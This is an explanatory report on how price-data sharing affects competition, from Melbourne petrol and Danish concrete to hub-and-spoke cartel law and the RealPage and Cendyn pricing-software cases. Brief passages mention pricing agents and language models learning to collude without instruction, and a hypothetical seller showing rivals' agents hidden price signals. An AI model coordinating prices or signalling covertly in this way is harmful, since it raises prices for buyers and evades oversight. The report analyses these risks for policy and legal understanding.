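The case ended in December 2015. Coles Express agreed to leave the service when its contract ran out in April 2016, which the ACCC called "an extremely positive step towards increasing competition". Informed Sources and the other four chains agreed to give drivers the same price data for free, at the same time as the chains received it. According to the ACCC's *Petrol price information sharing proceedings resolved*, this arrangement was to last five years from mid-2016.

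*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) used daily prices from 682 Melbourne stations to estimate how margins changed after Coles left. Coles's margin rose by 5.9 cents a litre and its rivals' margins by 3.4 cents, increases of roughly 50%. Coles lost about a third of its market share and its profits rose by only 4%, while its rivals' profits rose by 38% to 77%.

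The exchange of prices continued after the settlement, but it became one-sided. Coles could no longer keep up with the remaining subscribers' prices, while they could still follow its prices through Informed Sources, which sent people to record them once a day at about three-quarters of Coles's stations.

To explain why this raised prices, Byrne and colleagues use a model with two stations at opposite ends of a road. Travelling the full length of the road costs a customer t. If both stations set their prices at the same moment, each charges its own cost plus t. If one station has to choose first and the other can respond, the first knows that its rival will charge more if it does, so it charges cost plus 1.5t. The rival then charges cost plus 1.25t, which draws some customers away from the first station but is still higher than cost plus t. Heron's price rose for the same reason when the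 pricing software committed Finch to $4.86 a pack.

The part of the settlement meant to help drivers had little chance to work because virtually no new price-comparison apps appeared in Melbourne. As a result, drivers gained almost nothing from their new right to the data.

The study compares a two-way exchange with a one-way one, so it doesn't show that the original service kept prices low, or that prices would have risen if the ACCC had shut it down. In a later theoretical paper, *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024) again warn that removing only one participant from such a platform may not work.

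The sellers behaved much as they did in Keppo's experiment, although the result appears to contradict Keppo's, where hiding one seller's prices from its rival lowered the markup. In both, the seller without data changed its price less often and charged more, and the seller with data undercut it slightly. Perhaps the sellers in Keppo's experiment had been colluding more successfully to begin with, so their prices had further to fall. If so, taking data away from one seller could raise or lower prices, depending on how well the sellers were coordinating before.

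### Published prices in Denmark and Germany

Danish concrete producers used to publish list prices and give individual customers secret discounts, which averaged more than a quarter of the list price. The Competition Council thought buyers would get better deals if they could see what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 production sites and publish them by firm, usually about three months late.

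Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for the two grades rose by 15–20% within a year, while inflation was 1–2%. Around Aarhus, prices rose by 20–25% between April and July 1994. The timing fits the Council's release of its first figures on 8 April and its second on 5 July. The four plants' prices had differed from their average by as much as 30% but ended up within 2–4% of it, and the largest discounts disappeared.

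Construction was recovering at the time, which could also have raised prices. Albaek and colleagues argue that the recovery explains little of the increase, because the plants had plenty of spare capacity and cement, the main ingredient, was getting cheaper. They had no prices from before January 1994 or from regions where the Council published nothing, so they couldn't rule out other causes. Still, prices rose most around Aarhus, where the published figures covered almost the whole local market. They rose less around Copenhagen, where the Council sampled only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much. The Council stopped publishing prices in 1996.

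The producers' trade association could have collected the same figures, but a firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them. The Council solved this problem for the producers by checking invoices.

Germany's competition authority found that petrol stations already knew each other's prices well, but drivers did not. Since 31 August 2013, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, stations have had to report price changes in real time to a central database, which passes them to consumer information services. Apps and websites can use the data free of charge if they show it to drivers.

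Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026), in *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?*, studied what happened next. Montag reports in an article about the research that they compared German prices with those in France, which had no such change. Petrol became four to six euro cents a litre cheaper and diesel two to four. These reductions are large relative to a station's margin of only about ten cents.

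Petrol prices fell more than diesel prices, even though diesel drivers searched for prices more. Diesel drivers travel about twice as far, so they had probably been watching prices already and learned less from the apps. Prices also fell more where there were more competing stations and where local radio announced fuel prices. Within a year, 44 websites and apps were passing the data to drivers, whereas no new apps entered the market in Melbourne.

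### Four questions for a protocol

The cases differ in who reads the data, how quickly they get it, whether it covers future prices, and whether buyers can act on it.

| System | Who could read it | How fast | Future prices | Could buyers act on it? | Prices or margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline Tariff Publishing | Airlines in full, travel agents in part | At least once every working day | Yes | No, the proposed fares weren't on sale | Up, according to the department |
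| Informed Sources before the settlement | Subscribing chains | 15–30 minutes | Only through brief increases | Hardly, drivers got limited data twice a day | Up about 30% in 2007–2013 |
| Danish concrete | Producers and builders | About three months | No | A little, with old prices and few plants nearby | Up 15–20% |
| German fuel | Stations and drivers | Real time | No | Yes, through apps | Down 2–6 cents a litre |

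Prices rose in Denmark after three-month-old prices were published, while publishing live prices in Germany lowered them. The speed of publication doesn't explain this difference; who learned something new mattered more. Danish producers found out about each other's secret discounts, whereas in Germany drivers learned a lot and stations learned little.

Both rival sellers and shoppers' agents can read a UCP catalogue. In ordinary online retail, where shops already know each other's prices, this seems closer to the German fuel case than to the Danish concrete case. The Danish case is more relevant to markets where sellers agree discounts privately, such as building materials or industrial parts. A protocol that made those discounts readable could raise prices even if it also helped buyers.

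A hosted service that showed private offers only to sellers would resemble Informed Sources. According to the ACCC's *Mobil undertakes to not subscribe to petrol price information sharing services*, Mobil, a former subscriber, promised in 2014 not to subscribe to any service where subscribers must supply their own prices to see others' and know that others can see theirs. Those conditions are a useful test for a hosted service. An open catalogue doesn't meet them, because a rival can read it without supplying its own prices.

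A protocol can give buyers and rivals a price at the same moment, which is close to what the airline decree required of ATP, but they won't check prices equally often. Finch's agent may check its rival Heron's catalogue every minute, while a shopper's agent looks once, when someone wants a printer. Heron could raise the price of one slow-selling printer for ten minutes, as the petrol chains did with remote stations, and only its rivals would notice.

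**Does it cover future prices?** UCP catalogues list current prices, but a free-text notice that a printer will cost $209 from Monday serves the same purpose as a first ticket date. An arbitrary code attached to several products can link them as the airlines' footnotes linked routes. A seller could also hide a proposal in the price itself. Because catalogue prices can vary between sessions, Heron could in principle show $209 to an agent it recognises as Finch's while shoppers still see and pay $200. This would cost Heron less than any flare because it wouldn't lose any sales. An investigator who looked only at the prices customers saw would miss the proposal.

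**Can buyers act on it?** Buyers' ability to act on price information is the strongest reason to expect agent protocols to lower prices. A shopper's agent can compare many shops and buy from the cheapest in the same session, which is more than a German driver can do with an app. The effect should be largest where buyers now know least, but it depends on shoppers' agents actually comparing sellers. If most shoppers use an assistant that looks at only one or two shops, they may be no better off than Melbourne's drivers.

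The German reform may also have worked best at the start. About four years after the data became public, pricing software became widely available, and Assad and colleagues link that software to higher margins. A protocol could likewise lower prices while buyers' agents make better use of the price data than sellers' agents do, then lose some of that benefit as sellers' agents learn to use the same data.

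## When does the law treat an intermediary as the hub of a cartel?

Finch and Heron usually don't break competition law if they keep paper at $6 a pack only because each expects the other to match any price cut. A claimant has to prove that the two shops agreed or, in Europe, at least knowingly coordinated. A shared intermediary can be part of that proof, but only if the evidence connects the shops to each other as well as to the intermediary.

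### Why high prices aren't enough

The main US law against cartels, section 1 of the Sherman Act, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp explains in a 2026 essay that all three words require an agreement between independent actors, a requirement that has long hindered enforcement in markets with few sellers. Under *United States v. Apple, Inc.* (2015), a ruling on e-books by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, parallel conduct that doesn't result from an agreement is lawful even if it is anticompetitive.

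One reason for this is practical. A judge can order competitors to stop meeting or to cancel a deal, but can hardly order Finch to ignore the price on Heron's website when setting its own. A ban on matching prices would also stop sellers from matching price cuts, which is part of how they compete.

EU law reaches somewhat further. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers concerted practices as well as agreements. A firm may adapt to what it sees its rivals doing, but it must decide its policy independently. It may not have direct or indirect contact with competitors that influences their conduct or reveals its own plans, if the aim or result is to distort normal competition. UK law uses the same concepts. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can also investigate a whole market and remedy coordination there without establishing whether the firms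 reached an understanding, according to its *AI and collusion* (2026).

US courts also treat agreements differently depending on who makes them. Price-fixing between competitors, a *horizontal* agreement, is illegal *per se*, which means the court doesn't weigh its effects. Courts judge a *vertical* agreement, such as one between a manufacturer and a shop, under the *rule of reason*, which asks whether it harms competition on balance. A company accused of being a hub will therefore usually argue that it only made separate vertical deals.

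### A letter to eight film distributors

The classic US case is the Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939). In July 1934 O'Donnell, the manager of two affiliated cinema chains in Texas, wrote to eight distributors that supplied about 75% of the first-class feature films shown in the United States. He demanded that they require cinemas showing a film after its first run to charge at least 25 cents in the evening and not show it as part of a double bill. Most of these cinemas charged 15 cents or less. If the distributors refused, O'Donnell's chains would stop showing their films at the top price of 40 cents or more.

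Each copy of the letter named all eight distributors as addressees, so each knew that its competitors had received the same proposal. A distributor that accepted alone risked losing the cheaper cinemas' business to the other seven. If they all accepted, those cinemas would have few other places to get major films.

The government had no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the letter with each other. The Court inferred an agreement from the nature of the proposal, the way O'Donnell made it, the near-unanimous response and the distributors' failure to produce good evidence of an innocent motive. It ruled that competitors conspire if they accept an invitation to join a plan to restrain trade, knowing that the plan calls for concerted action, even if they never speak to each other.

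Courts still rely on this reasoning, but the facts may have been more complicated. *Interstate Circuit and Conspiracy Theories* argues that judges and scholars have repeated a mistaken account of the case for decades. One of the distributors partly owned the cinema company, which negotiated a deal with that distributor and its rivals. If that is right, the case is a poor example of firms silently accepting a letter. The Court also didn't need to infer a conspiracy to reach its result, because it held that the distributors' contracts with the cinemas were illegal even without an agreement among the distributors.

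### "I'll stop if they stop"

The evidence of a rim was much more direct when Toys "R" Us tried to keep popular toys out of warehouse clubs such as Costco. The clubs typically added 9% to the cost of a toy, while Toys "R" Us added about 30%. Toys "R" Us sold about a fifth of all toys in the United States and was usually the manufacturers' most important customer. Judge Wood (2000), in *Toys "R" Us, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, describes how the company used this position from 1992 onwards. It met each manufacturer separately to ask about its plans for the clubs. About ten manufacturers eventually agreed to sell the clubs only special items or packs, which shoppers couldn't easily compare with the toys in other shops.

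Ten manufacturers' separate promises to a large customer form a cartel only if the manufacturers also agree with each other. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that agreement, the rim, in the messages Toys "R" Us passed between manufacturers. The retailer told each manufacturer that it was talking to the others, and one of its executives testified that it had carried the message "I'll stop if they stop" between competitors. Mattel and Hasbro executives confirmed that their companies had gone along because their competitors were doing the same. At least seven manufacturers joined on the condition that their competitors did too. Toys "R" Us then collected complaints about any that broke the agreement, which gave the group a way to detect cheating.

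The manufacturers had been trying to sell more through the clubs and depend less on Toys "R" Us. A manufacturer that gave up the clubs on its own would have lost those sales to its competitors. The boycott worked. Costco's toy sales grew by 51% between 1991 and 1993, then fell by 1.6% while its total sales still grew by 19.5%.

In the *Opinion of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, one FTC commissioner argued that no rim was needed to explain any of this, because the retailer was so important that each manufacturer had "every unilateral incentive" to give in. Wood accepted that some of the evidence fitted this view. But the appeals court only had to decide whether substantial evidence supported the FTC's conclusion, and the executives' testimony did. A hub with a lot of power over its spokes can make a cartel harder to prove, because each spoke has its own reason to obey.

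### Apple and the e-book publishers

Apple's contracts with publishers came closest to proving the rim, the agreement among the publishers themselves, without other evidence. By 2009 Amazon was selling new and bestselling e-books for $9.99, which was about equal to or slightly below what it paid for some of them. The six largest US publishers feared that readers would come to expect that price and stop paying for hardcovers, but no single publisher could make Amazon change it.

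Apple wanted to open an e-book store when it announced the iPad in January 2010. It offered the six publishers the same contract. Each publisher would set the retail price of its books, up to a cap, and Apple would keep 30%. If another shop sold a book for less, a most-favoured-nation clause required the publisher to match that price in Apple's store.

For a new book that cost $25 in hardcover, Amazon had been paying the publisher about $12.50 for each e-book, whatever it charged readers. At Apple's original cap of $12.99, the publisher would keep 70%, or $9.09. (The court's figure is $8.75, which is 70% of $12.50.) If Amazon went on charging $9.99, the matching clause would cut the publisher's share to $6.99. So a publisher that signed alone would earn less on each copy Apple sold and wouldn't get rid of the $9.99 price. The contract made sense only if the publisher could also take control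 of Amazon's prices, and it needed the other publishers to do that.

Apple made sure that each publisher knew about the others. It told them that it was negotiating with all six on the same terms and would open the store only if enough of them joined. Later, it told them who had signed. Penguin would join only if four others did. Eddy Cue, who ran the negotiations for Apple, testified that he had tried to assure the publishers "that they weren't going to be alone". Over three days in January, the chief executives of five publishers called each other 34 times. All five signed and then got Amazon to accept the same pricing model. Their average e-book price rose by 23.9% within a year.

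Apple argued that the contracts served its own interests and so didn't prove that it had joined a conspiracy. The Second Circuit replied that a company can have its own reasons for joining one. It held that Apple had organised price-fixing among the publishers and that the *per se* rule applied to Apple too, although it didn't publish books. The dissenting judge agreed that Apple had organised the conspiracy but thought the law should allow it, because the conspiracy had helped Apple enter a market that Amazon dominated.

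### Wheels without a rim

The best-known example of a wheel without a rim is *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), a fraud case. Simon Brown, a broker, had used false applications to get government-backed loans for a number of people. Prosecutors charged them all with a single conspiracy, although most of the borrowers were connected only through Brown. The Supreme Court compared them to spokes without a rim, found several smaller conspiracies instead of one, and reversed the convictions.

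An antitrust claim failed for the same reason in *Dickson v. Microsoft* (2002). The claimants challenged Microsoft's software licences with three computer makers as a single conspiracy, but they didn't allege that the computer makers had agreed with each other. The majority therefore judged each licence by its own effect on competition. Claims of this kind usually fail when the licences are judged separately, because a deal with one manufacturer seldom harms a whole market.

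Hovenkamp puts less weight on the rim, the agreement among the competitors themselves. Hovenkamp considers collecting competitors' prices and sending back aggregated figures an information exchange, which is often lawful. The Supreme Court condemned one such exchange in 1921 and allowed another in 1925. But if the company running the exchange also gets each competitor to commit to the price it recommends, Hovenkamp calls the arrangement a full hub-and-spoke conspiracy, even if the competitors have made no agreement with each other. That view is hard to reconcile with *Dickson* unless each competitor at least knows that the others have made the same commitment. Courts have since divided over a similar question in cases on pricing software.

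### Plus factors and the guitar makers

Competitors rarely leave a record of their agreement, so claimants usually have to rely on parallel conduct and *plus factors*, which are facts that make an agreement a better explanation than independent decisions. The Second Circuit lists three common ones: a shared motive to conspire, conduct that would be against each firm's interest if it acted alone, and a high level of communication between the firms. A complex and unprecedented change in pricing can also count if several competitors make it at the same time for no other apparent reason. Evidence that fits independent conduct as well as it fits an agreement isn't enough, though the claimant doesn't have to rule out every innocent explanation.

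A claim against Guitar Center, the largest US retailer of musical instruments, failed for lack of such evidence. According to Lathrop GPM's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Class Action Conspiracy Case*, guitar buyers alleged that Guitar Center had conspired with Fender, Yamaha, Gibson and two other manufacturers. Each manufacturer had set a minimum price at which shops could advertise its guitars. The buyers said Guitar Center had pressed for these policies and the manufacturers had agreed among themselves to adopt them.

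Bea and Pregerson (2015) disagreed in *In re Musical Instruments* about whether the buyers' six plus factors made this plausible. Bea, writing for the majority, upheld the dismissal of the claim because a manufacturer had good reason to please its biggest customer whatever its competitors did, and the manufacturers had adopted their policies over several years. The buyers also relied on meetings of a trade association that had settled an earlier FTC case. National Law Review's *Guitar Center* reports that the FTC had accused the association of encouraging competing retailers to discuss minimum prices. But the buyers needed to show an agreement among manufacturers, and attending the same meetings didn't show one. Pregerson dissented because he thought the six factors together strongly suggested an agreement. According to Courthouse News, he found it especially suspicious that guitar prices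 had risen while demand fell.

The ruling came two months after the one against Apple, and Winston & Strawn's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Alleged Hub-and-Spoke MAP Conspiracy* (2015) noted that some might see a conflict between the two. Different evidence seems to explain most of that conflict. The case against Apple had gone through a three-week trial, with emails, phone records and a contract that was worth signing only if competitors signed too. The guitar buyers could point to parallel policies and a powerful customer, the explanation Swindle had preferred for the toy boycott.

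### The Lithuanian travel agencies

In the leading EU case, the software applied the price restriction itself. E-TURAS was an online booking system that Lithuanian travel agencies licensed to sell package holidays on their own websites. The Court of Justice's 2016 judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, describes the events. On 25 August 2009, the director of Eturas, the company that ran the system, asked at least one agency to vote on cutting the online discount from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the system's administrator sent at least two agencies a notice through its internal mailbox, saying that from 2 pm the software would automatically reduce any discount above 3% to 3%. The administrator wrote that the cap would help to "normalise the conditions of competition".

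Agencies could still give larger discounts, but they had to take extra technical steps to do so. Eight of them then advertised a 3% discount. Lithuania's Competition Council found that Eturas and 30 agencies had taken part in a concerted practice, and it imposed fines totalling 5 million litas, or about €1.4 million. The agency that had reported the scheme paid nothing. Other agencies objected that they had never read the notice, or had kept using the system only because they had no alternative. Some had sold no holidays through it.

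The Lithuanian court asked whether it could presume that the agencies knew about the cap and had agreed to it by not objecting. On knowledge, the Court of Justice held that national courts decide how much evidence they need, but the presumption of innocence prevents them from inferring that an agency knew of a notice just because the administrator sent it. With other objective and consistent evidence, a court may presume that the agency knew, but the agency must have a realistic chance to prove otherwise, for example by showing that it never received the notice or didn't look at that section of the system.

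An agency that knew of the notice and said nothing may have tacitly agreed to the cap. A concerted practice also requires market conduct that results from the coordination, but courts presume this link if a firm knows its competitors' plans and stays in the market. If an agency didn't know of the notice, the cap in the software isn't enough to prove that it took part.

An agency that knew about the cap could still clear itself by publicly distancing itself from it or reporting it to the authorities. Since the agency didn't know which competitors had received the notice, a clear objection to the system's administrator could be enough. It could also rebut the presumption that it had acted on the plan by showing that it had systematically given discounts above 3%.

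In both *Eturas* and *Interstate Circuit*, firms could become liable without ever speaking to each other, by going along with a proposal they knew was also meant for their competitors. The film distributors went along by changing their contracts, whereas the travel agencies only had to leave the software's settings alone. Under *Eturas*, a business that knows of such a setting runs a serious risk of liability if it does nothing.

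### When the service provider does the colluding

A firm may also hire someone who coordinates with its competitors without the firm's knowledge. In *VM Remonts* (2016), three companies bid to supply food to schools in a Latvian town. One had paid for outside help with its bid, and the person who prepared it also worked on the other two, using the first company's prices as a reference. The first company said it had not known this.

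The Court of Justice held that a company is responsible for an independent service provider's collusion in only three situations:

- The provider was really working under the company's direction or control.
- The company knew what its competitors and the provider were trying to do, and intended to contribute.
- The company could reasonably have foreseen their conduct and was prepared to accept the risk.

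The last of these matters most to a firm that rents a service without asking how it works. Suppose Finch, Heron and Wren use the same consultant to prepare their bids. Finch isn't liable just because the consultant secretly shows Finch's bid to Heron. But if the consultant had boasted to Finch that it knew what the other two would charge, Finch would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the consultant sharing bids.

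The provider can be liable as well. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, served cartels among producers of heat stabilisers, which are additives used in plastics. It organised their meetings, collected and passed on their sales figures, and offered to mediate in disputes. The European Commission fined it €348,000. AC-Treuhand objected that it didn't make or sell stabilisers, so it had no competition to restrict. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld the fine. Article 101 applies to a firm that isn't active in the affected market if it meant to contribute to the cartel's aims and knew, or could reasonably have foreseen, what the members were doing. A company that supplies a service without that knowledge or foresight isn't liable on this basis.

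### Four scenarios for pricing software

Enforcers often sort cases about pricing software into four scenarios that competition scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke set out in 2016 and 2017. The CMA uses these scenarios in its 2026 guidance, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) applies them to AI agents.

| Scenario | What happens | Does it need a hub? | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
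| Messenger | Competitors agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement | No | Clearly illegal |
| Hub and spoke | Competitors exchange sensitive information, or leave pricing decisions, through the same program or data service | Yes | Illegal if there is proof of an agreement or concerted practice |
| Predictable agent | Each seller's own program follows price increases and punishes cuts | No | Hard to reach without an agreement or concerted practice |
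| Autonomous system | Programs told to maximise profit learn to coordinate | No | Unsettled, and probably beyond cartel law if the programs don't communicate |

In a messenger case, people make an agreement and use software to carry it out. For example, two poster sellers on Amazon's UK marketplace agreed not to undercut each other and used pricing software to keep to the agreement. In 2016 the CMA treated them as an ordinary cartel.

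The position of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on hubs has become firmer. In a 2021 paper quoted by Addleshaw Goddard, the CMA called it "as yet unclear" whether authorities could object to hub-and-spoke cases without direct contact or a meeting of minds. In 2026 it warned that companies may break the law by using a pricing recommendation that they can reasonably expect to draw on a competitor's confidential information. Providers could also be liable if they base recommendations to competing businesses on confidential data from each. The CMA now offers leniency to firms that report an exchange of sensitive information through a shared algorithm.

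Which scenario a market fits can depend on facts that outsiders may not know. The German petrol stations would be predictable agents or autonomous systems if they had bought their software from different vendors, but they might be spokes if they had shared a vendor. Assad and colleagues couldn't establish whether they had. Calvano's Q-learners and the language models in Fish and colleagues' experiment belong in the autonomous scenario, because they couldn't communicate and nobody told them to collude. Addleshaw Goddard thinks the law could deal more easily with agents that write to each other, perhaps by holding the people in charge responsible for failing to put safeguards in place, though it says this would be new.

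### What a claimant has to show

In the United States, under section 1 of the Sherman Act:

- The competitors agreed with each other. The claimant can prove this directly or through parallel conduct and plus factors that make an agreement more likely than not.
- The intermediary knowingly joined or organised that agreement, if the claimant wants to hold it liable as the hub.
- The agreement unreasonably restrained trade. Courts presume this for price-fixing between competitors. Without a rim, the claimant has to show that each vertical agreement was harmful.

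In the European Union, under Article 101:

- Each firm took part in the coordination. Knowing of the plan and not objecting can be enough. If an independent provider did the colluding, the claimant has to prove one of the three situations in *VM Remonts*.
- The firms' conduct on the market followed from the coordination. Courts presume this if they stayed active there, unless they prove otherwise.
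- The coordination had the object or effect of restricting competition.
- The intermediary intended to contribute and knew of the scheme, or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk, if the claimant wants to hold it liable.

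## How have courts and legislatures treated shared pricing software?

In the United States, claims against shared pricing software have usually survived when claimants alleged that it pooled competitors' private data. Trial courts dismissed claims that lacked this allegation (Holland & Knight, 2026). Two federal appeals courts have reached opposite results on the same hotel software. The largest dispute, over apartment rents, has ended mostly in settlements, which show what enforcers want such software to stop doing but not what the law requires.

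### RealPage and the pool of private leases

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Dozens of tenants sued the company after a 2022 investigation by ProPublica. The federal government also sued in August 2024. In January 2025 it added six large landlords to its case, with ten states as co-plaintiffs.

In the amended complaint reprinted in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al.* (2025), the Department of Justice alleged that landlords sent RealPage data every night, including the length of each lease, the rent after discounts, and how many people had viewed or applied for apartments. RealPage's algorithm allegedly used the combined data from competing landlords to recommend daily prices to each one. According to the complaint, RealPage told one landlord that competitors' data could reveal when "we may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase".

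The department alleged that landlords had made two illegal agreements, one to give RealPage sensitive data for pricing their competitors' apartments and another to use the software to align their prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, arguing that no vendor without the same data could match it. RealPage estimated that it controlled at least 80% of that market.

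A Greystar manager testified that she understood that competing landlords' data went into a single pool. A RealPage vice-president said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". The department also alleged that RealPage tried to get its prices accepted by making it slower to reject a recommendation than to accept it, pressing landlords to turn on automatic acceptance, and having its own advisers act as a check on property managers.

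Fortune (2025) points out that landlords could still reject any price. ProPublica quotes a RealPage lawyer who said the company believed its use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies". RealPage and the Justice Department settled before either account was tested at trial.

### What RealPage may still do with data

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets different terms for two stages of RealPage's software. In *model training*, RealPage analyses past data to build models that predict, for example, how likely a tenant is to renew. In *runtime operation*, the software uses those models to recommend a price for a particular apartment.

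At runtime, RealPage may not use private data from other owners' buildings, apart from a narrow exception for new buildings. It may train on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from an active lease. A 15-month lease signed in January 2026 therefore stays out of the training data until it ends in April 2027.

RealPage also faces limits on how it uses other owners' rents. It may use them to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after seeing the new rent, and it may not use them to calculate a market rent. It also may not train any model on differences between places smaller than a state. A model could learn that tenants in Ohio renew more often than tenants in Texas, but not that demand is rising in one part of Cleveland.

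These limits make the data much less useful for watching competitors. In Denmark, concrete prices rose after the authorities published figures that were about three months old, so a short delay wouldn't have been enough. A year-old lease that RealPage can't connect to a particular city is very little help in telling whether the building across the street has just cut its rent.

RealPage is also barred from showing landlords each other's private data, even if it is old, averaged or anonymous. The ban on averages makes sense because a landlord can subtract its own figures from an average and learn about the rest, as with the three printer shops.

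One term restricts a shared pricing rule that uses no private data. When a building has little history, RealPage can use a *synthetic curve*, an artificial estimate of how demand or supply responds to price. The company may no longer use the same curve for competing owners in one metropolitan area. Otherwise, two new buildings could get matching prices simply because they had the same default settings.

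Public data remain available, including advertised rents, discounts and vacancies, and anything a landlord tells a "natural person" who reasonably presents himself as a prospective renter. The wording leaves open whether a quote given only to a renter's AI agent would count as public.

A landlord can also still enter what it knows about a rival's building, and the software may use this to price that landlord's own apartments, but RealPage can't train its models on the information or share it with anyone else. If landlords exchanged figures by phone and each entered them, the software could still use them, although the landlords would be taking a serious legal risk.

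### Limits on features, and who checks them

The settlement also changes features that could push rents upwards or discourage landlords from making their own decisions:

| Feature or practice | New rule |
|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord must set its own limits, including the largest increase or cut |
| Caps on daily price changes | The cap on increases must equal the cap on cuts |
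| Price ranges | Landlords must be able to let prices fall below the range as far as they can rise above it |
| Rejecting a price | RealPage may not discourage or obstruct it |
| Incentives | RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting prices, or its staff for getting them to accept |
| Surveys of landlords | RealPage may not collect private data this way for use in recommending prices |
| User meetings | No discussion of pricing strategies, or of market trends drawn from private data |

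A monitor will check compliance for three years, at RealPage's expense, and the department can extend that term by up to 18 months. The monitor can inspect the source code, interview staff and see how RealPage trains its models. This access matters because nobody could tell from the recommended rents alone whether a model was trained on leases that were 11 months old or 13.

The decree lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four. During the first five years, the department can also ask the court for further relief if the terms have not fixed the problem. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

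### Where the rent cases stand

*NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a federal judge approved the decree in May 2026. The decree settled only the federal government's claims against RealPage, and WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's case was continuing.

Several landlords have settled too. Courthouse News reports that the judge approved Greystar's agreement with the Department of Justice, and that Greystar separately agreed to pay nine states $7 million. LivCor also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and the judge approved the deal in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, filed in July. Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reports that the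 District of Columbia, which brought its own claims, settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million.

The tenants' settlements are much larger, with a fund of $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The fund covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. Strupp's (2026) *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* reports that a federal court has approved the deal. The court did not decide whether the defendants had broken the law.

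The settlements also leave open which legal test applies. In December 2023 the judge in the tenants' case declined to treat the alleged scheme as *per se* illegal and chose the rule of reason. A year later, a judge in Washington State applied the *per se* rule to similar claims against Yardi, another maker of rental software. A vendor's chances therefore depend on which test other courts adopt, even if everyone agrees on what the software did.

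### Las Vegas hotels and the software they shared

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of hotel guests' claim against Cendyn, a software company, and the owners of several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. It was the first case on pricing algorithms to reach a federal appeals court.

The hotels started using the software at different times, from 2004 to about 2014. Each sent Cendyn its private prices and occupancy figures and received recommended room prices at least once a day. A tool called RevCaster added competitors' public prices. Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations, and hotels could set the software to upload prices automatically. But the guests didn't allege that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to set another's price.

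The plaintiffs originally claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software, but they dropped this claim on appeal. They then argued only that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, raised prices. The appeals court therefore had to assume that the hotels had no agreement with one another.

Bea concluded that the licences didn't restrain trade in hotel rooms, so there was nothing to weigh under the rule of reason. A hotel that bought the software could still reject its prices or buy a competing product. Bea compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, who may affect a hotel's profits but isn't part of the supply chain for its rooms. For that reason, Bea didn't consider the licences vertical agreements in the usual sense.

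The opinion also argues that getting advice from the same source doesn't weaken the incentive to compete. Suppose a research firm tells several hotels that gamblers like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for late check-out, but each would still want to win the others' guests. If the law forbade this, hotels would have to avoid any adviser that their competitors already used.

The research example is a closer match for software that describes customers than for software that chooses prices. Whether shared pricing software weakens competition depends on its design, including whether it can check who else subscribes, which the software in Harrington's model cannot do. The guests' complaint gave the court little information on this point.

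The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that the panel's ruling creates a new type of agreement that is exempt from the rule of reason. The institute argues that a 1918 Supreme Court decision requires courts to test the effects of such agreements, and that experts agree shared pricing software can raise prices.

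The ruling is narrower than its result suggests. Bea wrote that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential information among the hotels. Being free to reject recommendations wouldn't protect hotels that had agreed with each other to follow them. The opinion also leaves open whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding control over its prices. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026.

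### Atlantic City hotels and the same software

On 29 July 2026, a different appeals court revived a claim against Atlantic City casino-hotels over Cendyn's software. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to let claims of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss.

In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), Judge McKee relied heavily on the allegation that the software processed each hotel's private data together with its competitors'. The trial judge had found no clear claim of pooling in the complaint, but McKee found several. The guests also alleged that each hotel knew its competitors' data fed into its recommendations, and knew that the competitors understood this too. McKee thought these allegations could supply the rim because they made it plausible that the hotels had committed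 to a common plan.

The trial judge also wanted more detail on how the algorithm exchanged information. McKee replied that the guests could hardly explain secret software before the court let them obtain evidence about it. At this stage, they only had to allege facts that made an agreement plausible.

The hotels pointed out that they had adopted the software over 14 years, which doesn't look like a coordinated decision. But McKee thought the important conduct was their continued use of it from 2018, by which time they had all adopted it. A hotel could have bought the software innocently in 2004 and joined a conspiracy later, once its competitors were supplying their data too.

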